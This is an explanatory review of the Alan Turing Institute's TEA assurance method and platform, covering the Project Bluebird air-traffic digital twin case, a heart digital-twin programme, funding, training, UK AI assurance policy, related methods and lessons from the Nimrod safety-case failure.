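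*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, the final report by Burr, Anderson and colleagues (December 2024), associates explainability with healthcare, accuracy with environmental modelling and safety with infrastructure. The most detailed TEA case for a digital twin covers air traffic control, which is infrastructure, but the team that built it chose accuracy rather than safety.

### Project Bluebird's assurance case

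Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Turing, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services. Its twin represents the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, where aircraft are en route between airports. The project holds records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

Researchers use the twin to train and test AI agents that tell aircraft when to turn, climb or descend, as a controller does. They can replay a real day's traffic and give an agent control of one block of airspace, called a sector. The twin then simulates the aircraft in that sector while the others follow their recorded paths. In simple scenarios it runs up to 200 times faster than real time, which helps agents that learn by trial and error over thousands of hours.

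The goal claim concerns the twin's versions of both en route UK airspace and Basic Training. It states that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Six context elements define the claim's terms:

- **En route UK airspace** is the London centre's high-level airspace and its civil traffic. Military flights matter only where they affect civil ones.
- **Basic Training** is a course for trainee controllers at NATS's college, which uses an artificial sector called Medway.
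- **The digital twin** is the software that represents aircraft, airspace and weather, replays past traffic and predicts where aircraft will go.
- **Sufficient fidelity** means that the twin represents the airspace realistically. It should include every relevant component in enough detail and produce nothing physically implausible.
- **Sufficient accuracy** means that the twin's output matches real data to within a suitable threshold.
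- **The intended uses** are training and testing AI agents, both in real sectors and in Basic Training. Other possible uses, such as planning routes, are out of scope.

The healthcare teams had looked for claims by lifecycle stage or core attribute. The Bluebird team instead followed the data through the system and used one strategy for each part of the twin.

| Part of the twin | Standard of comparison | Property claims |
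|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The data are realistic and relevant; they have sufficient quality and integrity |
| Virtual environment | Data from the pipeline | It represents real-world data well; it replays past flights accurately; it generates realistic synthetic data |
| Trajectory predictor | Replayed flights | The twin's copy of the training college's predictor matches college data; average predictions match real flights; the spread of predictions reflects real uncertainty |
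| AI agents | Experienced controllers, for most performance metrics | The connection between twin and agents preserves accuracy and fidelity; assessors can judge agents on key performance metrics; agents can explain their plans |

This structure helps the team find the source of an error. For example, NATS's records often label an instruction to descend when ready as an instruction to descend now. The simulated aircraft then descends too early, and the predictor looks wrong although the fault is in the data. The team uses radar tracks to see how long the pilot waited, and corrects the label. The structure also makes each strategy depend on the one before it, so an undetected fault in the pipeline would weaken all the later strategies.

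### From claim to evidence

Keane and colleagues work through two property claims in detail. One is that the predictor captures the variation among descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Descents are the hardest phase of flight to predict because procedures differ between airlines and between parts of the airspace. Controllers also usually don't know an aircraft's mass or how quickly its pilot will respond.

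The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), calculates an aircraft's rate of climb or descent from its energy balance. The rate depends mainly on thrust minus drag, multiplied by airspeed and divided by weight. BADA gives a single path for each type of aircraft in given conditions. Bluebird's predictor keeps the energy equation but learns drag and airspeed from past descents. At altitude h, it calculates drag as

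D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average drag curve, each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from that average, and each α is a weight for how much of that pattern to add. A similar formula gives airspeed. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws random weights from a distribution the team fitted to past flights. Two 737s can therefore descend differently, while the energy equation keeps both paths physically plausible. Setting all the weights to zero gives a single average prediction.

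To test the claim, the team compared simulated descents with real ones that it had held back from training. It measured the difference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance and the Wasserstein distance. The KS distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

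For the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent, the KS distance between simulated and real flights was 0.158 and the Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds. The KS distance means that the share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The KS distances for airspeed and rate of descent were similar, between 0.145 and 0.159.

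The team's assumptions and justifications explain how it chose this evidence.

| Assumption | Justification |
|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed is a relevant quantity to test | The model learns it directly, and it serves as a proxy for distance travelled |
| The KS and Wasserstein distances are appropriate measures | They complement each other: KS finds the largest gap, while Wasserstein is more sensitive to extreme values and uses the units of the quantity itself |
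| No fixed value counts as failure | BADA gives only one path, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for a spread of paths, and a suitable threshold depends on the data for each type of aircraft |

These justifications give readers reasons to accept the evidence as relevant to the claim. Burr and Leslie wanted warrants to do this in 2021, but TEA's current guide does not require it. The last assumption is a serious weakness, because TEA requires property claims to be falsifiable, and without a threshold nobody can say which result would refute this one. For now the team relies on whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of its model improve on old ones. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that the distances are difficult to interpret, but say a team could use them to show compliance if a regulator set limits.

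Other claims do have thresholds. Average predictions must at least be better than BADA's. In a test on one week of traffic from July 2019, the predictor's average error for descending 737-800s was 27% lower than BADA's for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent. The predictor's training data came from July to September of the same year, so the test does not show how well it works in other seasons or years.

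For Basic Training, college instructors suggested error thresholds of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. They thought errors below these would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. Pepper and colleagues found that average errors were well below both thresholds in all 31 practice exercises. Each average covers every aircraft, moment and run, so it could hide one aircraft that went badly off course. Keane and colleagues call for a stricter test in their framework, based on the largest error along each aircraft's path.

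The team's other detailed example sets the strictest threshold. It concerns GPT-5, an OpenAI language model used to generate practice scenarios from written prompts. For traffic in which no aircraft conflict, Keane and colleagues require the model to pass every benchmark, such as producing the requested number of aircraft. It did so after receiving automated feedback on its mistakes. More complex requests are harder to check automatically, so the team proposes that controllers rate the results.

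### Why the case leaves out safety and ethics

Keane and colleagues chose accuracy and fidelity because the twin is a research tool and does not direct real aircraft. They drew on European guidance for machine learning in aviation, but left its sections on safety, security, ethics and explainability for a later, larger case. Operational use would require a safety argument, stricter thresholds and a search for ways the system could fail. The safety argument would depend on the twin's accuracy, so it is reasonable to start with accuracy.

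The case goes partly beyond this scope by making claims about the agents' explanations and safety record, including whether they keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Keane and colleagues write that an agent must pass such tests. But if an agent fails, the twin may have worked as intended by exposing a dangerous program. A case about the twin needs to show only that it measures the agents correctly.

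Bluebird therefore offers little evidence about TEA as an ethical method. It shows that researchers, including Burr, can use TEA to organise a large technical argument, but they could already do that with GSN. Ethical assurance was supposed to add deliberation with affected people about what a principle should mean in a particular project. In Bluebird, controllers and instructors help to set standards as experts, but the case does not address them as people whose jobs the agents may change.

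NATS has adapted the twin into a platform called BLADE, which assesses people applying to become controllers. The accuracy case covers only the training and testing of AI agents, and a twin accurate enough for that purpose could still disadvantage some applicants, such as those with less simulator experience. To cover recruitment, the team would need to add a new context element and probably a fairness claim.

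The Alan Turing Institute has addressed explainability separately, in a teaching exercise called *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. The exercise describes a hypothetical supervised trial in which an agent recommends instructions and a human controller decides whether to issue them. It suggests four strategies, which concern the goals the agent learned to pursue, the controller's workload, monitoring during the trial, and governance. It also notes that an explanation can distract a controller who has only seconds to act.

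The exercise assumes that the agent has already passed an adapted version of Basic Training. In real trials in January and August 2025, assessors tested two other kinds of agent. In January, they rated one of these, which follows explicit rules, unsatisfactory in all four competencies. In August, they rated it satisfactory in three, which was not enough to pass.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. They describe the case as "a map of the Evidence that must be generated" and of the thresholds this evidence must meet. They planned to consult regulators and other experts at a workshop in March 2026 and to publish the whole case on the TEA platform.

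They do not appear to have published it by December 2026. It was missing from the Alan Turing Institute's *Case Studies* in April 2026, but that list may have been incomplete, since it also omitted the air traffic teaching exercise.

### The heart programme

According to the TEA Platform, Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins (CVD-Net), a research programme under Steven Niederer, has supported TEA since October 2024. Burr writes in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI* that two publicly funded projects use the method, one in healthcare and one in aviation. CVD-Net fits the description of the healthcare project.

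The programme is developing a twin for patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a life-threatening disease in which blood pressure is too high in the arteries of the lungs. UKRI's *Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins (CVD-Net)* describes a planned twin that would monitor each patient and forecast the progress of the disease, the response to treatment and changes in quality of life. The researchers also plan to demonstrate how the NHS could use such twins in care. They report that 173 of 196 people thought a smartphone app with a twin of their own heart health would be useful. This shows interest in the idea, but doesn't show that people would trust a particular forecast.

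CVD-Net's twin is therefore a more ambitious subject for assurance than the CemrgApp heart-scar tool, which measures tissue in a scan and does not predict what will happen to the patient. The Bluebird team can check its model of a 737 against thousands of similar flights, but a patient's twin has to be right about one person, and good average forecasts across all patients would not be enough to show that it is.

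The team has not yet made public exactly what it will claim about the heart twin. The TEA-DT final report included a case study from CVD-Net, and the project's draft pattern for health concerned explainability, so explainability is a likely goal. In September 2025 Burr presented the method at a heart-modelling workshop in Sheffield, with slides titled *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (Fickle Heart 2025)*. No completed assurance case for the CVD-Net twin appears to have come out by late 2026.

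Broader research on healthcare twins suggests that such a case would meet a need. *Realising the digital twin* (2026), a review in the journal *AI and Society*, found that claims about the value of these twins often lack empirical validation, and that there are gaps between what they promise and how they work in existing health systems. It recommends systematic assurance as part of the remedy.

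## The software, the training and the platform's place in UK AI assurance

Anyone can sign up to the TEA platform, where the Bluebird team planned to publish its case. A user adds a goal claim to an empty canvas or starts from a template. The options then depend on which element the user selects. In the version that Burr and colleagues described in 2024, for example, a user who selected a property claim could add another claim or a piece of evidence beneath it. The software guides the structure of the argument, but people have to judge whether the evidence is any good.

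Team members can comment on individual elements, for instance to question a piece of evidence, and can control who may view, comment on or edit the case. The Discover section holds cases and argument patterns that users have made public, and other teams can adapt the patterns. The TEA Platform still marks plugins as "Coming Soon". These would let outside developers add components and connections to other software.

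The MIT licence lets anyone use and modify the code, and organisations with sensitive data can run a private copy on their own servers. A private copy makes the tool practical for a hospital or a company but, unless the organisation publishes its case, removes the public scrutiny that Burr and Leslie relied on in their answer to ethics-washing.

A companion database, TEA Techniques, helps teams find ways to produce evidence. Ecosyste.ms' *TEA Techniques*, a snapshot of the database's code repository, lists 92 techniques under six goals: explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety and transparency. Each entry includes example uses and limitations. Three of the five SAFE-D principles (sustainability, accountability and data stewardship) are not among these goals, so a team working on one would have to search under related goals. The database has its own website, and the Alan Turing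 Institute's *Project Information* lists access from inside the TEA platform as a future feature.

In April 2024 the Alan Turing Institute team also discussed a formal mathematical model of assurance cases, which could communicate uncertainty and help users improve weak arguments. Such a model might eventually help a hospital decide how much confidence to place in a case. The team considered adding language models as an aid too. The platform currently has neither feature.

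### Funding and signs of use

Four outside grants have supported TEA, alongside continuing support from the Turing.

| Period | Funder | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub | Digital mental healthcare |
| April to December 2023 | Assuring Autonomy International Programme (University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation) | The diabetes and heart-imaging tools |
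| March to September 2024 | BRAID, a UK Research and Innovation programme on responsible AI | Digital twins |
| October 2024 onwards | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, through CVD-Net | Digital twins of the heart |

The first three grants went to Burr. The current one went to Steven Niederer for the whole heart programme, so TEA now depends partly on a project with a different main purpose.

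Public signs of use are modest. Ecosyste.ms' *assuranceplatform*, a snapshot of the tool's repository that appears to date from 2025, shows 29 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), eight forks (copies that others can modify) and one release. The repository's citation file dates version 1.0.0 to September 2022. An older count in the snapshot lists 14 code contributors, but two are automated programs and three people seem to appear twice, which leaves about nine people, nearly all from the Turing.

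Developers uploaded code 246 times in the year before the snapshot. The Turing team has also replaced much of the underlying software. In 2024 the platform's server ran on Django, a Python framework, but the TEA Platform's *Technical Documentation* now lists Next.js and Prisma, which developers use with JavaScript and TypeScript.

These figures measure interest among programmers better than use, because building a case on the website isn't recorded in the repository. The Turing does not appear to have published the number of registered users or completed cases. In June 2024, the University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* still described use by developers as a hope. The most substantial use since then is the airspace case by Keane and colleagues, including Burr.

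### Training and workshops

According to the planning notes from April 2024, users needed a high level of expertise to use the tool. The team addresses this partly through free training, which consists of self-paced modules, activities for group workshops and standalone guides. The TEA Platform's *TEA Skills and Capabilities Resources* warns that the material is unfinished and may refer to modules that do not exist.

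In *Assurance Trainee*, Burr drafted a first level of training with four modules. They introduce the method, explain the software, show how to use TEA during a project, and cover sharing assurance cases and working with others. An optional module describes the wider field of AI assurance. The Turing does not appear to have reported how many people have taken the modules or what they learned.

The best record of the team's work with outsiders is an appendix to the 2024 digital health report, which describes workshops held in 2023 for three groups. Burr and colleagues used the workshops mainly to develop the method and the platform. Three team members analysed the discussions separately and then agreed on the main themes. The appendix does not include attendance figures.

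The regulators' workshop included the Care Quality Commission, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and NHS England. Participants welcomed the idea of requiring developers to explain and justify how they had made a system fair. But they cautioned that fairness depends partly on how people use a system after the developer hands it over. Responsibility for checking is also divided, since one regulator may oversee a device and another the service that uses it.

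Developers and managers built part of a fairness case for an imaginary healthcare system. They said companies usually start thinking about ethics when someone identifies a specific risk, or when harm has occurred and the company fears for its reputation. Companies gave more resources to security and data privacy, where legal requirements are strong. This suggests that better software alone would not lead many companies to adopt TEA.

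Researchers working on the diabetes tool had trouble writing claims about fairness. Many of their claims instead described good project management, such as making someone accountable for the project. A team could fill a TEA diagram with such claims, all true and well supported, and still show little about whether patients are treated fairly. The researchers also noted that evidence which satisfies one audience may not satisfy another, and many wanted independent checks such as a review board.

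Later events reached other groups. Burr and colleagues scheduled talks by participants from health, infrastructure and environmental research, who had built assurance cases for their own digital twins, for the digital twins project's closing workshop in July 2024. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's councils, introduced the platform to local government. LOTI's *More than a checklist exercise* notes that developers often have to explain to the rest of their team why assurance deserves resources.

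### How TEA relates to audits and certification

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps a public catalogue of ways to assure AI. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes eight types of technique:

- **Impact assessment** anticipates a system's effects, for instance on equality or the environment.
- **Impact evaluation** examines those effects after release.
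- **Bias audit** looks for unfair bias in a system's data and outputs.
- **Compliance audit** checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law.
- **Certification** is an independent body's statement that a product, organisation or person has met a standard.
- **Conformity assessment** checks that a product meets the specified expectations before it reaches the market.
- **Performance testing** measures a system against set requirements.
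- **Formal verification** uses mathematics to establish that a system satisfies a requirement.

A TEA case can cite the results of any of these as evidence, but it does not replace them. For example, a case that a triage tool is fair could draw on a bias audit, an equality impact assessment and performance tests for each group of patients.

TEA is listed in DSIT's catalogue and in the catalogue of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Neither listing is a certification. DSIT says that listing a technique does not mean endorsing it, and the OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue. The OECD invites users to describe their experience, but its entry, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, shows no use cases.

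Certification also requires independence, which a TEA case usually lacks. Kaas and colleagues say that anyone affected by a system can use the tool, but that it may mainly interest developers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), drawing on Tim Kelly's work, describes how traditional safety cases are usually assessed. The developer prepares and reviews the case, then a certification authority checks it for major flaws in the reasoning and weaknesses in the evidence before deciding whether to accept it. TEA is voluntary and has no such authority, so a developer can publish a case that nobody outside the project has checked.

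### The UK's plans for third-party assurance

The UK government wants more third-party assurance, in which independent firms check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy, but third-party specialists were a small part of that market. DSIT does not mention TEA in the roadmap.

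DSIT considered certifying individual assurance professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms, and decided to begin with the professionals. It argued that best practice is still emerging, so certifying a process now could imply a consensus that does not exist. The same reasoning would count against giving TEA official approval.

The Turing did contribute to the roadmap through research on the skills AI auditors need. Auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms rely on in-house training because little of the available training is practical. TEA's curriculum covers some of these skills, but it teaches people to build an assurance case rather than audit one.

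TEA could also help with the roadmap's concern about access to information. Assurance firms often struggle to get information from clients, who worry about confidentiality and may not keep organised records. A TEA case would give an auditor an index to the developer's documents, but the auditor would still need permission to read them.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year, the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework and map the information that assurance providers need. BCS's announcement, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, lists the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, among the founding members, but not the Turing. The announcement doesn't mention TEA,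 and neither does *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose a central role in the UK's assurance industry for another public body, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. They suggest that the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool. A team could use Inspect to test a model and TEA to organise an argument about what the results mean, but the proposal indicates that interest in UK assurance has moved towards measuring the most capable models.

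### Related methods

York researchers Zoë Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues have developed their own pattern for ethical arguments. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2024) starts from the claim that using a system for its intended purpose is ethically acceptable overall. A team has to consider the system's benefits, its risks and its effects on human autonomy, and then ask whether these are distributed justly among the people affected.

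TEA lets a team argue for a single goal, so a system could have a sound case for explainability while exposing one group of patients to most of the risk. An argument that followed the York pattern would cover that problem, but it would take much more work because the team has to weigh very different benefits and harms against each other. For a small project, one limited claim may be more realistic, provided nobody mistakes it for a verdict on the whole system.

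Jianlong Zhou and Fang Chen's *E-LENS* (2025) also adapts safety cases to ethics. It begins with users' requirements and uses hazard analysis, safety engineering's systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Their example is software that shortlists job applicants. Starting from hazards could help a TEA team notice problems it might miss if it started from a positive goal, such as promoting health equity.

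Researchers and AI companies have also explored safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) describes several ways to argue that such a model will not cause a catastrophe. A developer might show that the model is incapable of causing one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave safely even though it could do harm. These cases keep the traditional goal of safety and focus on extreme harm, whereas TEA's examples concern systems with a defined use, such as predicting hypertension, and harms such as unfair treatment.

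### Whether assurance cases work

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how that safety case had failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

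Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise and missed the main dangers. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He criticised the length and obscure language of such safety cases, the lack of input from operators, and audits that checked only whether people had followed a process.

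Haddon-Cave still saw value in safety cases. He wrote that a careful one would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss of the Nimrod, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to direct authors towards finding dangers.

A team using TEA could repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case. A TEA diagram starts with the conclusion the team hopes to reach, and a team that already believes its tool is fair can collect documents that support that belief. Consulting the people affected should help, since they may not share the team's confidence. An independent reviewer would also help, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed.

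Burr and Leslie attribute this kind of failure to organisational culture more than to the method. This is a reasonable reading of the Nimrod case, but it limits the benefits that can be claimed for TEA. An organisation with a good culture might find the same problems with a simpler tool, and one with a bad culture could misuse TEA. Burr and Leslie also acknowledge that the evidence for the benefits of assurance cases is inconclusive.

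Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an NHS programme in which clinical teams wrote safety cases for the routes patients follow through care. Elisa Liberati and colleagues analysed 143 interviews and 13 of the teams' safety cases in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2024). Writing the safety cases helped teams find hazards, including some previously hidden, and participants broadly welcomed the approach.

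Writing a safety case also took scarce skills and time. Frontline staff could not fix every problem they found, and even hospital boards could not control some hazards. Senior managers had to decide whether to spend money on a risk in a safety case or on something that had already harmed patients. The study supports the claim that writing a case helps people notice problems, but it was not designed to measure whether patients became safer. Because it examined clinical safety, it offers only indirect support for using the method on fairness or explainability.

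No published study appears to have tested whether TEA improves the systems it is used on. The evidence consists of worked examples, workshops and participants' opinions, mostly gathered by the people who developed the method. This gap is common among tools for responsible AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which presents a different assurance method, cites a finding that two-thirds of such tools show no sign of empirical evidence that they are usable or effective.

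The same paper describes a proper test, in which researchers would assign projects at random to use the method or not, help organisations fix the problems they found, and follow the systems over time to see whether they improved. Such a study would be slow and expensive. A smaller study could give several teams the same flawed system, let some use TEA and others a checklist, and count the problems each team found. In 2024 the Turing team suggested comparing TEA with expert facilitation and with help from a language model, but it does not appear to have published any results.
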